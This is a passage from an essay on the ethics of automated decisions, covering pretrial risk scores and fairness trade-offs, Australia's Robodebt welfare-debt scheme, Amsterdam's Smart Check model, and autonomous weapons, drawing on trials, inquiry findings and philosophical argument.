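|---|---|---|
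| Pending charge | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier conviction for a misdemeanour | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Aged 22 or younger | none | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score on the scale from 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

Each jurisdiction writes its own table for turning the scores into a recommendation. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, scores of 4 and 5 lead to a recommendation of release under the strictest of four levels of supervision (Severson and Ferguson, 2024, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*). A 23-year-old with the same record would score 4 and 4, and the recommendation would be the next level down. The judge sees the scores and the recommendation along with other papers, such as the police officer's account of the arrest, and is free to ignore the scores and the recommendation.

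A risk score reflects how often past defendants with similar records missed court or got into trouble, and it is only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on a standard measure. This means that in roughly 64% to 73% of random pairings of a released defendant who missed court or got into trouble with one who did neither, the first has the higher score, compared with 50% by chance.

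### The simulated gain and the missing data

The best-known evidence that machines could improve bail decisions comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm more sophisticated than a points table on past bail cases, then simulated letting it decide whom to jail. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

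To run such a comparison, researchers need to know what every defendant would have done if released, but they can only observe the people judges released. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records, jails 40 who seem drunk or threatening, and releases the other 60, of whom 12 miss court. Someone working from the records alone might assume that the jailed defendants would have missed court at the same 20% rate, which adds 8. But if the judge was right about them, 20 of the 40 might have missed court. An algorithm that released all 100 would then appear to cause 20 missed court dates (12 plus 8) when it would really cause 32 (12 plus 20).

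Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because courts had assigned the cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. Because the two judges' defendants are similar, researchers can take the 90 the lenient judge released, whose behaviour after release is known, and have the algorithm pick the 20 riskiest to jail. They can then compare the remaining 70 with the 70 the strict judge released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they had to try several assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

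The same gap in the data affects routine checks of scores already in use. Severson and Ferguson had to leave out 9,901 cases because the defendant never spent time in the community before the case ended. Their results therefore show how well the PSA predicts outcomes for people judges were willing to release, who may differ from the rest.

The simulation also showed that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. The additional people that stricter judges jailed came from all levels of risk instead of only the highest.

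There are two reasons to discount the headline figures. "Crime" in the study mostly means failing to appear in court, so a 24.7% reduction is worth less than it sounds. The gain also depends on how much of the judges' work the algorithm takes over. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a reanalysis by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing human decisions where such mistakes occurred was clearly an improvement, but whether replacing all of them would help depended on how one weighed jailing against crime.

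### What happened when judges saw a score

In real courts the judge decides, whereas a simulation assumes that the algorithm does. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomised trial of how a modern risk score affects judges. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA scores and recommendation in even-numbered cases, and the judge decided the rest without them. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 people whose later behaviour they could follow for a year.

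| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Missed court | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New criminal activity | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent criminal activity | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to detect a change of two or three percentage points. But if the score had cut missed court dates by a quarter, as in the simulation, the rate would have fallen by about seven points, and the trial would very probably have detected that.

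The team returned to the same cases with a better measure of mistakes in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). They counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. Seeing the score made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. The judge agreed with the PSA recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, an increase of only about one decision in 18.

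Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse. It was for cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge working alone, and much of the extra bail would have fallen on people who didn't need it. Which system is better depends on how bad an unnecessary demand for cash is compared with a failure to prevent misconduct. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly better if the unnecessary demand is at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, the judge was better even if it is only about a third as bad. At lower weights, the data didn't show which was better, and the PSA alone wasn't clearly better at any weight they tried. They also gave the defendants' records to Llama 3, an open language model, and it too was harsher than the judge, though this is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.

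These results are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. The design may also understate the effect, because a judge who sees the score in half of all cases could learn its logic and apply it to the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reuses the Dane County data with simulated judges to examine how such design choices can change the measured effect.

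A larger trial in four Utah counties turned out differently. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The judges were much harsher than the PSA, which recommended release without bail for about two-thirds of defendants. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without bail when they didn't see the score and 23.6% when they did. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, police rearrested about 16% of the defendants in the first group within two years and 17% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Utah, the score seems to have spared some people cash bail with little or no increase in crime.

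The PSA used the same nine facts and points in both states, but the local recommendations and the judges were different. Knowing how well the PSA predicts would not have been enough to tell that its recommendations would be harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah.

Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score estimates what people will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Some defendants would stay out of trouble either way, and some would reoffend either way. Bail stops others from committing a crime, and it may cause some to commit one, for instance if they lose their job while in jail. Defendants with the same score can respond to bail differently, so ranking people by risk does not necessarily identify those whose detention would prevent a crime. How one assesses the results of the Utah trial therefore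 depends on one's values. The more one thinks bail harms the defendant, the better the decisions of judges who had the score look.

### How judges use the advice

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges simply follow the machine, as is commonly feared, and report that judges often override its recommendations. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), researchers asked eight judges to think aloud while using the PSA. The judges paid more attention to the individual facts than to the scores, and one said, "I kind of pretty much disregarded the risk scores." Most decisions made with the PSA do not count as automated under the definition used here, because a judge still considers the person's case.

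Overriding a risk score improves a decision only if the judge knows something useful that the score leaves out. One study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm by drawing on details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, even though such addresses hardly predicted misconduct. In Virginia, where judges receive a risk score at sentencing, those who departed from its recommendation tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

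Advice can strongly affect judges' decisions even when the prediction stays the same, as happened in Kentucky. Judges there already knew whether each defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In the spring of 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those. In June the legislature passed a law recommending no money bail for low and moderate risk. The economist Alex Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk with those just above it. Lenient decisions rose by 50% for those below the cut-off and did not change for those above it.

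Albright's explanation, as McKay describes it, is that the law changed who would take the blame. The public notices when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see when a jailed person would have been harmless if released. A recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature. This is useful if judges have been jailing people to protect themselves from blame. It also makes the officials who write the recommendations partly responsible for what follows. Sharing the blame could also make judges harsher, and McKay notes that new recommendations in another setting increased the detention of immigrants.

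### Why fairness measures conflict

A score that helps on average may still treat some groups unfairly. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a commercial score sold by Northpointe, was biased against Black people. They obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk, and among those who did, they were about half as likely to have been labelled low-risk. Northpointe answered that the high-risk label meant the same thing for everyone, since Black and white defendants given it reoffended at about the same rate.

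Both sides had their facts right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the two kinds of fairness are connected by a formula:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend, so p/(1−p) is the number of reoffenders for each person who does not reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders who are not labelled high-risk, so 1−FNR is the share who are. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, so (1−PPV)/PPV is the number of false alarms for each correct high-risk label. Multiplying p/(1−p), 1−FNR and (1−PPV)/PPV gives the false positive rate, FPR, which is the share of people who would not reoffend but are labelled high-risk. ProPublica attacked Northpointe's score because its FPR differed between groups, and Northpointe defended it on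 the grounds that its PPV was equal.

Suppose a score that labels people high-risk has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the score correctly labels 300 of them. Because only 60% of labeled people reoffend, the score must also label 200 people who do not, or 40% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group, the base rate is 25%, so 250 people reoffend and the score correctly labels 150 of them. It also labels 100 people who do not reoffend, or about 13% of the 750 non-reoffenders. The label is equally reliable in both groups, but non-reoffenders in the first group are three times as likely to receive it.

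In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the same PPV and FNR as in the example, those base rates would produce false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. No algorithm can avoid such a gap while keeping PPV and FNR equal across groups, unless it predicts perfectly. To lower the first group's false positive rate in the example to 13% at the same PPV, the score would have to miss 80% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%.

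A court could instead set a higher cut-off for Black defendants. This could equalize the false positive rates, but the court might then treat a Black and a white defendant with the same predicted risk differently because of race. Many people would call that unfair too, and this unfairness would be deliberate. Equal PPV seems the better standard for the label itself, because each defendant can demand that the court hold them to the same standard of risk as anyone else. A large gap in false positive rates is still a good reason to make the consequences of the label milder. If a high score leads to reminders about court dates instead of jail, a false positive does the defendant very little harm.

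The formula applies to any yes-or-no judgement, including a judge's decision to jail someone without using a risk score. Going back to unaided judges would leave the conflict in place and make it harder to see, because judges do not publish their error rates.

### What a jailed defendant could object to

A defendant might complain that it is wrong to jail someone because of what similar people have done. The 21-year-old gets two of his points because of how other young people have behaved, and he can't change his age. The complaint is weaker against the points he got for missing a court date, and stronger where a score penalises poverty, as Kentucky's did in 2011 by adding a point for anyone without a verified means of support. Yet leaving out a group characteristic can also be unfair. Women tend to reoffend less than men with similar records, so a score that leaves out gender may overstate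 women's risk.

Judges rely on group statistics too, though less openly. They can't predict what a stranger will do without some idea of how similar people behave. Judges say they weigh many factors, but in one experiment a simple rule using at most two of them best matched the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan adds that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge varies from day to day. What a judge can offer is attention to facts that are not in the table. This is a good argument for holding a hearing, whether or not the judge also has a score. (Whether a judge must also understand moral reasons is a separate matter.)

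The more serious objection is to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, whether or not a machine is involved. A court detains a defendant intentionally, for the benefit of others, whereas a taxi company does not intend its cars to hit anyone. Anyone who believes in moral constraints should therefore demand a high probability of serious harm, which these scores seldom establish. In Dane County, 5.8% of defendants were linked to new violent activity. Even if the rate were three times as high among flagged defendants, about five of every six of them would have done nothing violent. The threshold view could allow detention to prevent a likely murder, but hardly to prevent a missed court date.

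Another complaint, and a strong one against COMPAS, is that people cannot contest a score they cannot examine. According to *Psychological AI*, the tool uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and its owner keeps the formula secret, so a defendant can't tell whether an entry is wrong or how much it matters. The secret formula also adds little accuracy. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. These participants had an advantage over real judges because they read short, tidy descriptions and immediately learned whether each answer was right. When researchers withheld that feedback, people did considerably worse.

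The complaint is much weaker against the PSA, because anyone can look up how it assigns points. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to list all nine facts and all three scores in each report, so a defence lawyer can spot a conviction that belongs to somebody else. A judge's intuition is harder to check, although a judge can listen to an argument and respond. In Utah, the defendant had no chance to argue at this stage because the judge decided from the file. The lack of a hearing there made the decision harder to contest than the score did.

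A defendant could also object that the score predicts arrests, not crimes. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research acknowledges this by calling the outcome "new criminal arrest". If 30% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police arrest half of the offenders in one and a third in the other, the arrest rates will be 15% and 10%. A score trained on arrests will treat the first neighbourhood as 50% riskier, even though people in both offend at the same rate. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence of racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that different races commit at similar rates. The gap between 51% and 39% in Broward County may partly reflect policing, in which case the label was equally reliable only at predicting who would be arrested.

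This objection is the hardest to answer by comparing scores with judges, though judges read the same arrest records and rarely learn of crimes that police didn't detect. A score can make the problem worse by making a distorted record look like a measurement, but it can also make the distortion easier to study and correct. Missed court dates are sounder to predict because the court itself records them, and their number doesn't depend on where police patrol. A county worried about biased arrests could use only the PSA's score for missed court dates and respond to high scores with text reminders or rides to court.

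### Use and rules in 2025 and 2026

Pretrial scores remain common in the United States. Imai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that dozens of jurisdictions give judges the PSA. An undated survey, *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, counted 11 entire states and 178 more counties using it or one of several other common tools. Some states require a particular tool by law or court order, some require counties to pick one, and others leave the matter alone. (The European Union restricts some kinds of crime prediction outright.)

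Much of the oversight involves checking whether a score still predicts outcomes. California's law on pretrial tools, SB 36, has led to public validation studies of four of them, and California Courts' *Pretrial Release* also offers recommendations for reducing bias. The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* extended such checks from Bernalillo County to the whole state. JSP's *Evidence to Move Forward*, a January 2026 report for Multnomah County, Oregon, examined the PSA there to help the county decide what to do next.

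Officials can also change what a score is for. Until April 2023, the harshest entries in Bernalillo County's table read "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions". The county replaced them with the strictest level of supervision, on the grounds that the tool was meant only to guide how closely to supervise people after a judge had decided to release them. The supervision levels stayed the same. If judges respect that limit, a person wrongly rated high-risk gets more check-ins instead of being jailed, and a much smaller benefit is needed to justify that error. A validation study cannot show whether judges respect the limit, or whether they decide better with the score than without it. A county needs a comparison like the ones in Wisconsin and Utah to find out.

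## Australia's automated welfare debts

In September 2016 the Australian government began sending 20,000 letters a week to current and former welfare recipients. In each letter, it asked the person to check an employer's record of their pay that didn't seem to match what they had declared. Many people who never saw the letter, or couldn't find their old payslips, ended up with a debt to the government, often of thousands of dollars. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Officials planned for most cases to go from letter to debt without anyone at the welfare department looking at them, whereas a judge who reads a pretrial risk score still decides what to do with the defendant.

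### How an annual income became a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who loses their job can get help then, however much they earned earlier in the year. But employers told the tax office only what they had paid a worker over a longer period, possibly the whole financial year. According to the overview by the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services used a computer to compare tax records with welfare records and asked people to explain any discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Wherever the result was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the system recorded an overpayment, and the department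 demanded the money back, often with a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, or A$2,000 in each. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully declaring no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have A$13,000 of undeclared income from the half of the year when she earned nothing. Under a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 would get only A$50. The system therefore calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. The penalty adds A$585, although she owes nothing.

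The average would have been right if the employer had reported the actual dates she worked and her pay had never varied. But Peter Whiteford, who analysed welfare data for the commission, found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, according to ANU Reporter. He writes in The Conversation that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The mistakes also didn't cancel out. People claim benefits when they are earning little, so their average over a year tends to be higher than their earnings in the fortnights they claimed for.

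Even people who cooperated could get a false debt. People were asked in the letter to confirm the employer's name and the total, and the woman in the example could truthfully confirm both. Nobody warned her that the system would then use her answer to assign her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight.

### What automation added

For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and welfare records and occasionally averaged people's incomes, usually with their agreement. But it treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Each year it picked about 20,000 of the files most likely to involve large overpayments. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Robodebt sent out about 20,000 letters every week. The department could afford this only if officers did much less, so it steered people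 online and deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters.

It also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients now had to disprove a debt that nobody had established, sometimes using payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department had the legal power to demand records from employers, but it left the task to recipients, who were less able to get them.

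This would have mattered less if most people had replied, but in a 2015 pilot about 60% did not. Letters often went to old addresses or to online accounts people no longer checked, and the system treated a missing reply much like an admission. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

A formula also makes mistakes in a different pattern from a group of officials. Suppose 100 officers each misjudge 5% of their cases, for different reasons. A second officer would probably catch many of these mistakes. A faulty formula gets every case of the same kind wrong, and running it again produces the same wrong answer. Cave and colleagues' worry about software faults in mass-produced machines applies equally to a single division sum in one government department.

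One advantage of errors with a common cause is that a single proven mistake is evidence about thousands of others, and one correction can fix them all. The department wasted this advantage. When a tribunal set aside a debt because averaging could not prove it, officials fixed that person's case and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants couldn't easily learn from them. The commission called Robodebt a systemic failure on which individual appeals "could make no impression", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023).

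In early 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, introduced a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, but the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts in later versions of the scheme. Staff had also averaged incomes by hand in 2015, before the online system existed. An official who has to apply the same formula to the same figures will reach the same result as the computer, so a human check protects people only if the official can look for other evidence and act on it.

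Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that difficulty tolerating uncertainty is one reason so many people saw the system's flaws but didn't challenge its output. That may explain some of the behaviour of junior staff, but not that of senior officials, who had good reason to know that the scheme was unlawful and went to some trouble to hide this.

### The warnings

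In 2014, before the scheme began, the department compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but the comparison showed that averaging was not a reliable way to calculate what a person owed. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with it.

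In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, received a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet a few weeks later said that no change was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. The commission concluded that one official had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that the head of the department knew the proposal was misleading but kept quiet. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why a change in the law was no longer considered necessary.

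By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about false debts. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had raised concerns the year before, wrote to the head of the department, who failed to engage with her concerns. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. Officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was sound. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials left it in draft.

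Two court cases ended the practice. In the first, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero instead of defending averaging in court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. That November the Federal Court declared the same in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the government stopped raising debts on that basis. The commission could name the people who had known and what they had done, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind that might follow a driverless taxi's crash.

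By then, some people had paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't prove otherwise, and others had spent months fighting a false debt while debt collectors pursued them. The commission wrote that people had been "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Two mothers told it that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debts. The commission linked a third suicide to the scheme and was confident there had been others, though nobody can count them reliably.

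That description also applies to people who really had been overpaid. If an averaged debt happened to match what someone owed, the demand cost them no more than a properly calculated one would have. But the department still wronged them, because it accused them without evidence and its notices didn't explain how it had worked out the sum, so they couldn't check it.

### Savings and false accusations

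The government presented the scheme as a way to protect taxpayers. Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and ministers said they were recovering public money from people who weren't entitled to it. Officials insisted they averaged incomes only as a last resort, after giving people the chance to correct the record.

This case is partly reasonable, because welfare agencies do overpay people, and never checking for this is unfair to those who report their income carefully. But the commission heard that there was very little outright fraud, and the method was hardly a last resort if it was used on three-quarters of the people in the system. More importantly, a person's failure to find a payslip is not evidence that they earned money.

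The department also pointed out that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics took this to mean a 20% error rate. Both sides overlooked the more serious errors. These were among the 80%, because averaging had produced so many of those debts. The other 20% had received a worrying letter for nothing, but they did not end up with a debt.

The scheme didn't even save money. These are the commission's estimates for the financial years from 2014–15 to 2021–22, as the Attorney-General's Department reports them:

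| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget | 4,772 |
| Savings obtained | 406 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost | 565 |

The savings came to less than a tenth of the amount promised. The old manual reviews had probably already found most of the money, but officials had assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies meant about as many debts. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

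In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Many others were affected but had not paid, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. After an early class action, the government paid victims about A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share this money, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme's net cost comes to more than A$1 billion when the new compensation is added to the commission's estimate. Reuters (2025) gives a total of A$2.4 billion for repayments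 and compensation, but this seems to include cancelled debts that people had never paid, because the refunds and both rounds of compensation come to only about A$1.3 billion.

It is easy to condemn a scheme that loses money and harms people, but harder to say what would have been wrong with this one if it had delivered the full A$4.772 billion. Some of that sum would not have been a real saving, because collecting a false debt only moves a loss from the budget to the person who pays it. Even the whole sum would have been worth only about A$190 to each of 25 million Australians, spread over eight years. Anyone who thinks that no number of cured headaches could outweigh a death might also think that no number of A$190 gains could outweigh a suicide.

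But that argument is incomplete, because a government could spend A$4.772 billion on hospitals, and lives would then be at stake on both sides. Any method of recovering overpayments will accuse some innocent people, as the old manual reviews must occasionally have done. If no saving could justify the risk of a false accusation, the government would have to stop recovering debts.

It is better to ask what the government gained by accusing people without checking. It could have looked for the same overpayments and asked employers for pay records before demanding anything. It had expected to gain A$1.1 billion from its first 866,857 reviews, or roughly A$1,270 from each. If a proper check would have cost A$300 per file, the government should have weighed that A$300 saving, rather than the full A$1,270, against the risk of sending the woman in the example a false demand for A$6,435. Perhaps careful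 checks would have been worthwhile only for the largest discrepancies, as under the old system, in which case the government should have let the small ones go.

Saving money can therefore justify some risk of false accusation, provided that the agency has real evidence, listens to replies and corrects its mistakes. Demanding money from people without evidence is very hard to justify this way when the agency could have obtained the evidence by writing to their employers. Someone who holds the threshold view would set aside the constraint against doing so only to avoid something like a catastrophe, and a gap in the welfare budget is not one. The policy was also hard to justify ex ante to people with irregular work, who faced most of the risk for the same small gain as everyone else.

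Officials soon knew of identifiable victims as well as statistical ones. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had killed themselves and that their families partly blamed the scheme. The department had names, files and time to stop, but it went on averaging incomes for more than two years.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, let independent experts examine the rules behind them, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also suggested a public body to audit such systems for fairness. Amsterdam took many similar precautions with Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

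Smart Check scored each application using 15 facts about matters such as the applicant's housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender or ethnic background. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see which facts contributed to a score. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in its public register of algorithms, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

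An investigation was still unpleasant, because officials could demand bank statements, call people in for meetings and visit their homes. But a wrong flag led to an unnecessary investigation rather than a debt, because the city had to find evidence before it refused anyone. Australia used its data-matching to select people for investigation before Robodebt, and could have continued to do so.

Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, reports that the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship, compared with 13.7% of those with it. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. By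 one other measure, the model did worse for Dutch citizens, since about 40% of the flags they got were wrong, compared with 33% for non-citizens. The model had learned from past investigations, so it may have picked up the prejudices of the caseworkers who chose whom to investigate.

The city tried to correct this by giving more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not. It gave less weight to Western applicants who had not warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had. On the test data, the gap between the two groups almost vanished, but the model became less fair to full-time parents.

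In the summer of 2023 the city tried the revised model on real applications for about three months. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations went up instead of down, and investigators were hardly any more likely to find a problem than before. The city announced in November that it was shelving the project.

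Some of the extra investigations are easier to explain than the reversed bias. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A model trained on such data tends to overestimate how many cases warrant investigation, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have fixed that.

City officials had believed they could prevent fraud and protect people's rights at the same time, but after the pilot they decided that this system did neither well enough to keep. The journalists drew a broader lesson from the conflict between fairness measures, which had also arisen over COMPAS, and from how helping one group had hurt another. The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes their project as an investigation into whether a risk assessment algorithm can ever really be fair. The pilot is weak evidence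 for such a general doubt because it was short and the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

The city didn't need to settle that question to make the right decision. It had accepted some risk of wrongly investigating people in return for fewer and better-targeted investigations, but its pilot produced neither. Australian officials had similar warnings from their own tests, including the 95% of averaged debts that didn't match and the 60% of people who didn't reply. They wrote a briefing on the 2015 pilot for the head of the department but never sent it.

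Dropping Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's welfare checks fair. The work went back to caseworkers, who in the city's earlier tests had been more likely to wrongly investigate women than men.

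## Weapons that choose their own targets

Unlike the machines that taxi companies and welfare agencies use, an autonomous weapon is meant to kill people. It fails when it kills people the army had no right to attack, such as civilians and soldiers who have surrendered. Some philosophers and engineers think machines could make those deaths rarer, but others think a machine should never choose whom to kill, however few mistakes it makes.

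### Definition and present use

UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Nobody has to approve the individual attack, but people still build the weapon, decide when to switch it on and may be able to take control of it. *Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who points out that a fully autonomous system is "never completely human-free", because somebody at least has to program it.

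A remotely piloted drone such as the Reaper isn't autonomous in this sense, since a person decides when it fires and at whom. Neither is a decision support system, which recommends targets to an officer. In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, Shany and Shereshevsky think this difference matters because the officer can still decide not to attack. In practice the difference may be small. An officer who has to approve 200 recommended targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each. If the officer accepts nearly all of them without looking further, the machine's recommendations largely determine who dies, so the decision is automated even though the weapon isn't autonomous. Shany and Shereshevsky doubt there is good evidence that officers defer to machines this much.

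The public knows little about how armies use autonomous weapons. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that more than 100 countries called for binding rules in November, citing AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But "AI-powered" could describe a weapon that finds its own targets, a drone that steers itself to a target its pilot has chosen, or a program that recommends targets. Navies have long had guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, but those aim at objects. Machines that pick out people raise harder moral questions, and no reliable public count exists of how often they are used that way.

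### Saving civilians and soldiers

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist behind the Ethical Governor, is the best-known defender of autonomous weapons. He holds that armies may use them as long as fewer people die than when humans do the fighting, and he expects them to put civilians at less risk than human soldiers do. This expectation is plausible. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may shoot in case it is carrying a bomb. A machine can wait, since the army would lose only equipment if the bomb went off. Haiden (2025) notes in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* that a machine also has no desire for revenge.

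The computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects autonomous weapons to put civilians at greater risk, but there is little evidence to settle the matter. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, observed that most of what scientists had contributed to the debate was asserting or justifying their best guesses. Madock writes that autonomous weapons have already reduced suffering in the right circumstances, but gives no figures. Some researchers argue that remotely piloted drones have spared civilians, and others dispute it. But people choose the drones' targets, so the drones' record can't show how well a machine would choose.

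Better evidence would be hard to collect. Waymo can divide its taxis' crashes by the miles they drive and compare the rate with that of human drivers on similar streets. War has no equivalent of miles driven, and the two sides often disagree about whether someone killed was a fighter. If commanders use the machines only where there are few civilians, the machines will look safer than soldiers who fight in towns. Enemies also adapt to trick the machines, which pedestrians don't normally do with taxis. Simpson and Müller expect soldiers to learn which camouflage fools a robot and to hide behind human shields, so a weapon with a good record this year could do badly next year.

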